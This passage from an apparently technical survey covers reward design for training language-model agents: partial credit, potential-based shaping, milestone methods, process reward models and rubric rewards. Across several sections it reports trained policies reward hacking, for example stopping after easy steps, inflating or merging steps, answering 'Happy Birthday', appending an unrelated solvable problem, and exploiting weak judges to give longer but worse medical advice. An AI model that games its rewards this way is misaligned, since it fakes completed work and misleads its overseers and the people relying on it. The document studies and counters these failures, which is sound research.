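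These results are harder to reconcile with those of Li and colleagues, who found no reliable gain from linear credit. One difference is that this model had learned almost nothing from the all-or-nothing reward, so partial credit had more room to help. Nearly half of the training prompts asked the model to revise an earlier program, and Fu and colleagues note that revisions of failed programs rarely succeeded when the prompt didn't include what was wrong. They also used groups of 8 rollouts instead of 16, which makes groups without a success more common.

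The reward also differs in counting only the tests passed before the first failure. If the tests go from simple to demanding, k measures how far a program gets, much like the pipeline's levels. A program that handles only small inputs would then stop earning reward at the first large input, even if it passed some easier tests later. If the order is arbitrary, the reward is too, because the same program could earn 0.04 or 0.64 depending on where its one failing test falls.

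### When kept credit is worth trying

The first thing to measure is how many groups contain no success. Only 14% of the pipeline agent's groups of eight have none, so an all-or-nothing reward is the safer choice there. Linear credit could even make this agent worse, because it now averages 0.48 under that scheme and would earn 0.50 by always diagnosing the fault and never attempting a repair. At a success rate of 2%, where 85% of groups have no success, kept credit becomes worth the risk.

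In that case, the best-supported way to use partial credit is as a warm-up, switching to all-or-nothing rewards once most groups contain a success. If successes stay too rare for that, the trainer can keep the partial credit but add a separate reward for finishing and leave out the division by the spread. Tests that nearly always pass or fail together should share one weight. These precautions come from experiments on short programs, so a trainer who applies them to long agent tasks should also run an all-or-nothing version for comparison.

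Partial credit should also not make up for damage. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trains agents on 1,700 tasks with a reward that allows partial credit. When a task comes with tests of existing behaviour, the agent must pass all of them to earn anything. Its reward is then the share of newly requested checks that it meets. A run that passes the existing tests and meets 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25, but a run that meets all 12 and fails one existing test earns 0. An agent that changes nothing passes the existing tests but earns nothing unless the code already meets some of the requested checks.

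Before training, developers can score a few worthless attempts, such as an empty program, a fixed answer, and a run that stops after the first easy step. If any of them earns more than the policy's average real attempt, the policy will probably learn to produce it. During training, developers should plot the share of finished runs separately from the average reward. If the reward rises for many updates while the share of finished runs stays flat, and a growing number of runs stop at the same level, the policy is probably learning to collect partial credit without finishing the task.

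## Rewarding steps during a run

When a run earns partial credit for a correct diagnosis but the repair fails, GRPO still gives both steps the same advantage. Trainers can instead reward each step as it happens. They then have to decide how much each step is worth and how to stop the agent from collecting step rewards without finishing the task.

### Credit that a failed run pays back

In an early experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a reward whenever it moved towards its goal. It learned to ride in circles, because it was rewarded for moving towards the goal but not penalized for moving away.

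Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to avoid this problem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Their method gives each state of the task a number Φ, called its potential, which can be any measure of progress. A step from state s to state s′ then earns

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the discount factor γ is 1, or slightly less if later rewards should count for less. When γ is 1, moving away from the goal costs exactly what moving towards it earned, so a lap is worth nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that such rewards, known as potential-based shaping, leave the best policy unchanged. Apart from rescaling the original reward, any other change may make a worse policy look best, unless the trainer knows more about the task.

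In tasks that end, this guarantee requires a potential of zero at every end state, whether the run succeeded or failed. To see why, add up the shaping rewards of one run without discounting:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(end) − Φ(last state)] = Φ(end) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the first and last states cancel. If Φ(end) is zero, every run gets the same total shaping reward, −Φ(s₀), however far it went. Suppose the potential in the pipeline task rises by 0.25 with each completed step. A run that reproduces the fault and finds its cause gains 0.25 twice, then loses 0.5 when it ends without a fix. If the potential didn't drop to zero at the end, the run would keep the 0.5, and the agent might again get the most reward by stopping after the diagnosis.

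The same cancellation limits what shaping can do. Ordinary GRPO adds up each rollout's rewards and compares the totals. Without discounting, shaping adds the same amount to every rollout's total for a given task, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the mean. A group of eight failures therefore still gives no signal, even if the failures were very different. Shaping can help only if training computes a separate advantage for each step.

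Some learning algorithms estimate how much reward will follow each action. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that adding shaping rewards has the same effect on these algorithms' updates as setting their initial estimates to the potential. A good potential is therefore a good first guess at how promising each state is.

### The chance of finishing as a potential

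For a task with an all-or-nothing reward, the natural guess is the probability of finishing from the current state. In the sequential model, this is the product of the pass probabilities of the remaining steps. At the start of the pipeline, it equals the overall success rate, 0.216. It rises to 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24 after the agent reproduces the fault, 0.4 after it finds the cause, 0.8 after it writes a fix, and 1 when all tests pass.

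| Step | Chance of finishing before the step | Chance after passing it | Reward for passing | Reward for failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault | 0.216 | 0.24 | +0.024 | −0.216 |
| Find the cause | 0.24 | 0.4 | +0.16 | −0.24 |
| Write a fix | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Pass all tests | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 | −0.8 |

The final 1 is the outcome reward for a finished repair, because the potential has to return to zero at the end. The last step therefore earns 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2.

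Reproducing the fault is worth 0.024, about a tenth of the quarter point it earned with equal credit. In general, if p is the probability of passing a step and V is the chance of finishing the task after passing it, then passing adds (1 − p)V to the reward and failing subtracts pV. Passing a step therefore earns a lot if the policy often fails it but is likely to finish after passing it. A hard step earns little if the run will probably fail later anyway.

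These rewards average zero at every step, so they can serve directly as advantages. With one point per step, a run in the earlier group of eight failures that found the cause but wrote no fix got an advantage of +0.58 for the whole run. With these rewards, the same run gets +0.024 for its work on reproducing the fault, +0.16 for its diagnosis, and −0.4 for its failed attempt at a fix. Training can then reinforce the diagnosis without teaching the agent to stop there.

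All these values depend on the current policy. If training raises the chance of writing a fix from 0.5 to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the value of finding the cause rises from 0.16 to 0.29, because a diagnosis now usually leads to a fix. The value of writing the fix falls from 0.4 to 0.08. The trainer must therefore re-estimate the potential during training, but should keep it fixed within each batch of rollouts so that the rewards still cancel.

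If a policy has never finished the task, its own runs put its chance of finishing at zero in every state, so no step earns a reward. A sequential model fitted to several agents can give a nonzero estimate by combining the policy's own ability with the difficulty of the late steps, which it estimates from stronger agents' runs. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well those difficulties hold for this policy.

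### How far ahead to look

In the table, each step's credit is only the immediate change in the chance of finishing. A trainer could instead credit a step with that change plus all later changes in the run. Reproducing the fault would then get −0.216 if the run later failed and +0.784 if it finished. Since 24% of the runs that reproduce the fault go on to finish, the average is still 0.024. But the standard deviation is 0.43, so it would take over 300 such runs to reduce the standard error to 0.024.

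Using only the immediate change removes this noise but makes training depend on an accurate potential. Suppose the agent has found the cause and can either write a quick patch or look for a careful solution. The quick patch fixes the failing case 80% of the time, but only 30% of those patches pass all the tests, so 24% of attempts complete the repair. The careful approach keeps the original rates: it fixes the failing case 50% of the time, and 80% of those fixes pass all the tests, so 40% of attempts complete the repair. But the potential is 0.8 after any fix, so the average reward is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.24 for the patch and 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0 for the careful approach. Training would therefore favour the patch, and the penalty for its later failures would fall on the test step.

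Potential-based shaping does not change the best policy, but that guarantee covers the total reward of a run, not each step's immediate reward. Rewarding a milestone can therefore mislead training when runs reach it in states of very different quality.

### Three ways to find milestones

In 2026, several groups trained agents with milestone rewards that depart from potential-based shaping. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents BEACON, a method that takes its milestones from observable changes in the environment. These milestones include picking up or heating the right object in ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents explore through text, and reaching a page closer to the right product in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

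BEACON divides each run into segments that end at milestones. The action that reaches a milestone earns the full milestone reward, and each earlier action in the segment earns 5% less than the one after it. Actions after the last milestone earn nothing, and a run that fails keeps what it has earned. The advantage of an action is then

advantage of the whole run + (reward of the action − average reward per action in the group)

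The first term is the usual GRPO advantage. The second compares only runs that reached the same milestone. Suppose the milestone reward is 1, and one run reaches it in 5 actions and another in 15. Their average rewards per action are 0.90 and 0.72, so the second term averages about +0.09 for the faster run and −0.09 for the slower one. This term favours fast segments and the actions just before a milestone. Because it averages zero over the two runs, it does not raise the advantage of every run that reaches the milestone, as a fixed bonus would.

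A 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks when trained with BEACON, compared with 72.8% when trained with GRPO. The gap was widest on tasks that need more than seven actions, where the model completed 92.9% with BEACON and 53.5% with GRPO. In WebShop, BEACON's success rate was 75.6%, compared with 56.8% for GRPO.

The researchers changed or removed parts of the method to find where the gain came from. When they divided runs at random points instead of at milestones, success on ALFWorld was 74.2%, barely better than with GRPO, so the milestones themselves mattered. With half the milestones dropped, success was still 82.8%. But when the researchers removed the advantage for the whole run, success fell to 23.4%. The agent could then learn to reach milestones in ways that led to failure later, much like the quick patch. The same change lowered success on WebShop much less,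 to 67.9%, probably because reaching the right page there usually leads to a correct purchase.

Most environments don't identify milestones. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes ADMIRE, a method for training agents that operate phone apps from screenshots. A language model reads a successful run and lists its key points, such as "Search button clicked". It revises the list when the agent finds a better route. During training, a program compares the description of each action with the next milestone and counts the milestone as reached if the meanings are close enough.

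ADMIRE rewards successful and failed runs differently. In a successful run, only the steps that reach a milestone earn extra reward. In a failed run that reaches k of K milestones, every step earns k/K, and the steps that reach a milestone also earn a bonus. The weight of this credit for failed runs shrinks as training goes on.

On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, ADMIRE raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 32.8% to 44.0%. Training with an outcome reward gave 39.7%, about five tasks fewer than ADMIRE, and a process reward that scored each step gave 36.2%. A fixed list of milestones written by people gave 41.4%, so having the model update the list added little here. Removing the k/K credit from failed runs hurt performance most, while keeping its weight constant did no harm.

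*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds milestones by merging all rollouts of a task into one map of the states they visited. Every state that a successful run passed through before the end is a candidate milestone, and states that recur only in failed runs are treated as traps. The method scores each candidate by how strongly it is associated with success, how many successful runs pass through it and how well connected it is. It then checks whether steps into the candidate bring the agent closer to the goal and do better than other steps from the same starting point.

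Each state gets two potentials, one that rises as the agent approaches a milestone and one that rises as it approaches a trap. The method rewards a step for raising the first and penalizes it for raising the second, but ignores decreases in either. An agent that moves away from a milestone loses nothing, so in principle it can earn the same credit again by coming back. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring decreases gives up the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

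On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, *MileGPO* succeeded 94.6% of the time. GraphGPO, an earlier method that credits each step by its distance from success on the same kind of map, reached 91.5% when the researchers reran it. On WebShop, *MileGPO* reached 78.6% and the GraphGPO rerun 74.8%, but GraphGPO's developers had reported 78.7%, so the advantage there may come from differences in training. Giving every candidate milestone equal weight lowered *MileGPO*'s success to 89.7% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, slightly below the GraphGPO rerun on both, so using unreliable milestones can be worse than using none.

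| Method | Source of milestones | What it needs first | Credit in a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEACON | Changes in the environment | An environment that reveals progress | Kept |
| ADMIRE | A language model's summary of a successful run | At least one success on the task | Kept, with a weight that shrinks over time |
| *MileGPO* | States that successful runs passed through | A success in the current group | Kept, minus penalties for approaching traps |

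The requirements matter most on tasks where nearly every rollout fails. BEACON can still compare failed rollouts if they reach milestones, and ADMIRE can if it has an earlier success to use. MileGPO has no milestones when every rollout in a group fails, so it can only penalize states that the rollouts keep returning to.

### Models that score every step

When nobody can define milestones, a trainer can have a model, called a process reward model, score each step. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of score. One gives the probability that the run will succeed from that point, as the sequential model did for the pipeline. The other rates whether the step itself is correct.

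A trainer can use a probability of success as a potential, so that the reward for each step is the change in the score. This doesn't work with a correctness score, because a sound step gets a high score whether or not it brings the run closer to its goal. For example, an agent that rereads a log file ten times may get a high score each time without making progress.

Liu and colleagues report that process reward models are often better than models that score the final result at choosing among several finished answers. Their advantage in training is less clear, because noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking. Ranking finished answers doesn't change the policy, but training does, and the policy learns to exploit weaknesses in the scores.

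### Sum, mean, minimum or product

The trainer also has to combine the scores of a run's steps. Suppose a process reward model gives correctness scores between 0 and 1 to a pipeline run with four steps. The agent reproduces the fault (0.9), finds the cause (0.8), writes a poor fix (0.3) and runs the tests properly (0.9). The table compares this run with three variants:

| Run | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
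|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| First step split into three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 | 4.7 | 0.78 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| Stops after the first step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Writes a good fix | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.52 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, an agent earns more by splitting an easy step into three than by repairing the pipeline. Adding easy steps also raises the mean, but by less. The minimum doesn't change, and the product falls. The product has the same form as the sequential model's chance of finishing if each score is the probability of passing that step after passing all the earlier ones.

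But with the mean, the minimum and the product, the run that stops after its first step scores highest, because it has no later steps to lower its score. Adding an outcome reward of 1 for a finished repair corrects this by raising the last run's score to 1.85, 1.8 and 1.52 respectively. With the sum, the run with the split step still scores higher than the last run, by 4.7 to 4.4.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) observed both problems in training. The researchers trained a process reward model on people's judgements of steps in mathematical solutions, then used it to train other models to solve problems. In the summed version, each step's credit was its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%.

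One of their examples shows the cause. The solution has three planning steps, then six that carry out the plan, some of them wrong. The planning steps got good scores, and summing the scores made the policy more likely to produce them and less likely to produce the wrong steps. The policy therefore learned to plan without solving the problem.

The other version, called PURE, gives every step up to and including the worst one the worst step's score, and gives later steps zero. In practice, a formula approximates this by giving low scores much more weight than high ones. For the same example, this made all nine steps less likely, especially the first wrong one. Training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. The best version scored 49.3% on the five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for a model trained only on whether its final answers were right. On one benchmark, it reached the same accuracy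 with about 30% as many updates.

Using the minimum only delayed the reward hacking. At around update 270, the policy began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, which is the extreme case of stopping after the first step. The process reward model scores each step without information about whether another step follows, and it did not penalize these answers.

Cheng and colleagues then added a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the training problems. This reduced the hacking and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of the gain over the version without this reward came from one benchmark, a 2023 contest with 40 problems, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four, the average rose by only 0.6 points. But two other models also did best with the combined reward, so the evidence that it helps is stronger than the evidence for how much.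 When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores in the combined reward, one model learned to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates.

### More steps, fewer steps or another problem

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tested several reward formulas with a process reward model that outputs an explained verdict on each step and then a verdict on whether the whole solution is right. The policy exploited each formula in a different way.

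When the final verdict was the only reward, the policy learned to add a second, unrelated problem that it could already solve. The reward model judged the added solution and gave full marks. Rewards reached their maximum while accuracy on the real problems fell to almost zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving no reward unless the response contained exactly one answer and nothing after it.

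They also tried a partial score:

reward = 0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (1 if the final verdict is positive, otherwise 0)

The policy learned to split simple arithmetic into ever smaller steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps at update 80 and in 39 steps at update 270. If one step is wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of correct steps from 95% to 97%. This adds only about 0.01 to the reward, but GRPO can magnify that difference. The reward kept rising during training, yet this formula led to the lowest accuracy of the four compared.

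Another formula caused the opposite problem by dividing the reward by the number of steps. Each correct step in a solution with n steps earned 1/n, so a correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1. The policy learned to put its whole solution into one step, which earned 1. Cheng and colleagues found something similar with a baseline that penalized responses with more steps. Their policy ended up writing one enormous step. An agent can inflate or merge steps because it decides where one step ends and the next begins.

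The most accurate formula used the step verdicts only to decide which steps received the solution's advantage. If the advantage was positive, the correct steps received it and the incorrect steps got zero. If it was negative, only the incorrect steps received it. Accuracy averaged 44.0% on three sets of competition problems, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone and 38% for training on known answers. Two of the three sets have only 30 problems each, so the ranking is uncertain. Without a penalty on the number of steps, this formula also led to step inflation, because the reward model missed most of the errors in very long solutions.

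A more cautious approach uses step rewards only to punish clear mistakes. *HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts reward when an agent repeats an action and gets the same response, or sets itself a subgoal involving an object that isn't there. Simple rules detect these mistakes from the environment's responses. Because no step earns reward, an agent can't gain by adding steps. It could still avoid penalties by doing very little, so this approach also needs a reward for finishing.

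### Removing the step reward during training

Step rewards may be useful early in training and harmful later. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers by choosing shots, ordering them, cutting them to length, and adding sound and transitions. The last task, called Fine Cut, took the untrained model 87 turns on average, compared with 15 to 22 for the others.

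A judge scored every turn, and a separate model graded the finished edits that needed judgement. The advantage of turn t in run i was

A(i, t) = outcome advantage of run i + λ × (score of turn t, compared with the same turn in other runs)

The researchers compared three versions over 50 updates. One used only the outcome, one kept λ at 0.5, and one lowered λ from 0.5 to zero between updates 20 and 30. They tested each final model four times on 81 tasks from films not used in its training.

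| Training | Average score, all tasks | Score on Fine Cut | Tool calls per run | Runs that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Constant step reward | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Step reward lowered to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With a constant step reward, the model looked at more images, reasoned for longer and corrected itself more often. The judge rewarded this behaviour, which seems to have helped at first. After update 30, the step reward kept rising while the outcome score fell. The model continued to gather evidence and often ran out of turns or tokens before it delivered an edit.

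Lowering the step reward to zero kept much of the closer inspection and let the model finish. The benefit was mostly limited to Fine Cut and to putting shots in order. On the other two tasks, training on the outcome alone did slightly better. Fine Cut may have benefited more because its runs mixed helpful and harmful turns more evenly, and a single advantage for the whole run can't separate them. In the untrained model's Fine Cut runs, the judge rated 17% of turns helpful and 36% harmful, compared with 55% and 9% for choosing shots.

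Two features of the experiment limit how far the result applies. Zhao and colleagues chose when to lower the step reward after seeing where the constant version went wrong, and a trainer with a new task wouldn't know that in advance. The formula also compares turns by their position in the run. At turn 12, one agent may be looking for shots while another is already adjusting the sound, so a difference in their scores is weak evidence of which agent chose the better action.

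The constant weight did no harm in ADMIRE, possibly because the agent has to reach a fixed number of milestones in order, so extra actions don't create new ones. A judge that scores every turn has no such limit. The need to remove a step reward may therefore depend on whether the agent can keep earning it without getting closer to completing the task.

### Step rewards for the pipeline

In the pipeline, a program can define the steps by states it can check. The first step is complete when a command reproduces the fault, and the third when a code change fixes the failing case. The second, finding the cause, normally appears only in the final report, so the trainer would need the agent to submit its diagnosis during the run. Each state should count once, however many commands the agent uses to reach it, to prevent both step inflation and step merging.

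The trainer should then reward each step with the change in the estimated chance of finishing, and keep the outcome reward throughout. To discourage quick patches that reach a milestone but leave the work in poor condition, the trainer can mix each step's advantage with the advantage of the whole run, as BEACON does. The trainer should also compare the estimated chances with actual success rates. If the estimated chance after a fix is 0.8 but only half of the new policy's fixes pass the tests, the agent is getting too much credit for writing them.

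## When training exploits a rubric, and which repairs work

A program can check whether a fix makes a failing case work, so an agent can't easily fake that milestone. Written reports are easier to fake because a judge sees only the text, and one sentence may satisfy a criterion even if the agent didn't do the work it describes.

Suppose half of ordinary incident reports are good, and 80% of the good reports link to the relevant log entry, compared with 20% of the bad ones. A report with a link is then good 80% of the time, so the link is a useful sign of quality. But a link takes only one line to write. If it earns a point, the policy will learn to add one to every report. A report with a link is then good only 50% of the time, and the criterion no longer separates good reports from bad ones. Before training, a test model correctly estimated that the criterion had high discrimination, but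 that estimate doesn't apply to the new reports. Rubric Response Theory can update its estimates during training, but it rates each criterion by how well its verdicts agree with those on the other criteria, so it could miss a policy that fakes many criteria together.

Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being useful once it becomes a goal.

### The same price for easy and hard criteria

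A weighted sum gives each criterion a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical advice, compares correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care with reminding the patient to drink fluids. If both earn the same number of points, a policy that maximizes expected reward has no incentive to favor the decision, which requires clinical reasoning the policy may lack.

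With GRPO, the policy also learns to meet the easy criterion sooner, because many groups of rollouts contain answers both with and without the reminder. The policy rarely gets a difficult decision right, so few groups contain a correct one.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a scoring rule can direct effort towards real work. In their model, a student divides a fixed amount of time among several activities. The teacher sees only the marks that result:

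F_i = f_i(α_1i x_1 + … + α_mi x_m)

Here x_j is the time spent on activity j, α_ji is what an hour of it contributes to mark i, and f_i is an increasing function with constant or diminishing returns. The teacher combines the marks into a grade, and the student chooses whatever division of time gives the highest grade. In their classroom example, studying helps with both the test and the homework, while each form of cheating helps with only one:

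| One hour of | Contribution to test | Contribution to homework |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 |

Suppose marks grow in proportion to effort. An hour of studying raises both marks by 2, an hour of cheating on the test raises only the test mark, by 3, and an hour of copying raises only the other mark, by 3. Cheating or copying is therefore the fastest way to raise a single mark, but matching an hour of studying on both marks takes 2/3 of an hour of each, or 1 hour and 20 minutes in all. This lets the teacher make studying the best choice by balancing the weights. If the test counts for a share w of the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 to the grade, cheating on the test adds 3w and copying adds 3(1 − w), so studying is best if w is between 1/3 and 2/3. If the test counts for 80%, cheating on it adds 2.4 and the student cheats.

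If cheating and copying each contributed 5 an hour, they would earn the student the same marks in 48 minutes as an hour of study, so no weights could make the student study.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's main theorem covers every grading rule in which a better mark never lowers the grade and improving at least one mark always raises it. If any such rule gets the student to divide their time as the teacher wants, some weighted sum of the marks does too. Whether a suitable rule exists depends only on how much each activity contributes to each mark, but the right weights may also depend on the total time and on how quickly returns diminish.

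For a rubric, this suggests choosing criteria that the same honest work satisfies. It also shows that weights can fail even when each criterion is reasonable. The theorem assumes that the student understands the rule and always wants a higher score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead considers people who only need to pass and may not fully understand how the evaluator decides. Keeping a rubric secret from a policy gives little protection, because each update moves the policy towards whatever scored well, whether or not it has seen the rubric.

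### Wrong verdicts and incomplete rubrics

A policy can earn undeserved points because the judge applies the rubric wrongly or because the rubric leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

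Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical verdicts, and 10% of its verdicts were passes that the panel rejected. To see whether training exploited such errors, the researchers checked the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit every 25 updates. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
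|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

These rates cover only the credit added during training. They are conservative because credit counted as valid if even one panel member accepted it. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points under the weak judge. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by update 200, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

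Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake the judge had made:

| Mistake | Share | Example from an incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the time and the cause, and the report gives only the time |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | The report says that some data may be wrong, and the judge infers a warning not to use it |
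| Accepts something on the right topic but not what the criterion asks for | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the cause, and the report describes a symptom |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. A better judge therefore reduces the problem without removing any kind of mistake.

The researchers also found a warning signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, had it write ten answers to each question, and calculated how probable the same policy found those answers with and without the rubric:

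gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question and rubric)]

The logarithms are averages per token. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Under the weak judges, the gap stopped closing or began widening again partway through training, while the judges' own scores kept rising almost to the end. In all four runs, the gap reached its best value within 100 updates of the best panel score.

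Correct verdicts from the judge did not stop training from exploiting the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, a panel of models using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

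The rubrics' weighting is a plausible explanation for why models judging without a rubric preferred the untrained model. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% to criteria that rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. After training, answers met 43% of the first kind, up from 28%, and a slightly smaller share of the second. They were also nearly three times as long. But this evidence is correlational, and each configuration had only one run. The models judging without a rubric were also told to look especially hard for false claims and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors, which probably strengthened their preference for the untrained model.

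### Better coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal but attributes it mainly to adding up the points. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a weighted sum of rubric points as the reward, and repeated the training three times. They measured coverage with HealthBench's criteria for each case, which resemble the training rubrics. They measured appropriateness with separate criteria from physicians, such as whether the answer makes an emergency referral clear.

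Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came early; in a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 updates. After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. It answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria, one of which requires a referral that isn't buried in text.

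The measured fall in appropriateness depends heavily on the judge. It was 28 points with the researchers' judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose ratings agree with physicians' almost as well as physicians' ratings agree with each other. A judge from the same family as the training judge gave a fall of only 8 points. Appropriateness fell under both judges, but it is hard to say by how much.

The researchers also tested the reward before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed, in points out of 100. They compared the weighted sum with two grouped versions, in which an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group.

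| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | Rewritten groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Rewording alone changes the reward by about a point, so smaller changes mean little. Under the weighted sum, removing the key recommendation barely lowers the reward, and naming one extra item more than offsets the loss. A trainer can easily run this test on any rubric. The test also shows a limit of grouping, since even its best version lowers the reward by only 2.2 points when the key recommendation is removed.

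### Criteria that must hold together

The method that the researchers propose, ProRubric, has a language model sort 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. The model then rewrites each group as one description. If q_i is 1 when an answer complies with criterion i and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = Σ (weight of group k × product of all q_i in group k) / Σ (weight of group k)

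Missing one criterion makes the product zero, so the answer loses all the group's points. Each description also ends with a failure clause, a condition that fails the group whatever else the answer contains. In a rubric about pain after a car accident, for instance, an answer fails the group on emergencies if it presents the situation as non-urgent. Points from other groups can still make up for a failed one.

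An incident report shows the difference. Suppose a rubric has six criteria worth one point each, arranged in three pairs:

| Group | Easy criterion | Hard criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Says that some data may be wrong | Names the tables that people must stop using |
| Cause | Gives the time of the failure | Identifies the true cause |
| Prevention | Recommends better monitoring | Specifies a check that would have caught this fault |

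One report meets all three easy criteria and no hard ones. Another covers the damage fully and nothing else. Under a weighted sum, the first scores 3/6 and the second 2/6. With conjunctive groups, the first scores 0 and the second still scores 2/6, so GRPO now favours the report that identifies the data to avoid.

Grouping also changes which improvement increases the expected reward most. If the criteria are independent, raising the probability of meeting one criterion increases the expected reward in proportion to the group's weight times the probability of meeting the rest of the group. Suppose the policy meets each easy criterion 90% of the time and each hard one 20% of the time. Under the weighted sum, raising the probability of meeting any criterion by ten percentage points adds 0.017 to the expected reward. Under the grouped rule, the same increase adds 0.007 for an easy criterion and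 0.030 for a hard one.

The researchers trained models with these rewards and several alternatives. All values are averages over three runs, except those for the untrained model.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
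| Weighted sum, plus a criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with four grades per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric, plus a criterion for appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so adding up the points caused part of the loss. Length alone doesn't explain it. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely helped, and ProRubric's answers scored better than these shortened answers despite being longer. But even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may still have contributed.

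Four grades per group worked as well as pass or fail, and so did one overall mark from 1 to 10, so the table doesn't favor strict conjunction in particular. Under both alternatives, no single criterion earns points by itself. The table also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that rubrics leave things out, because adding one missing criterion to the weighted sum helped almost as much as grouping. Combining the two repairs worked better than either alone but left the model well below where it started.

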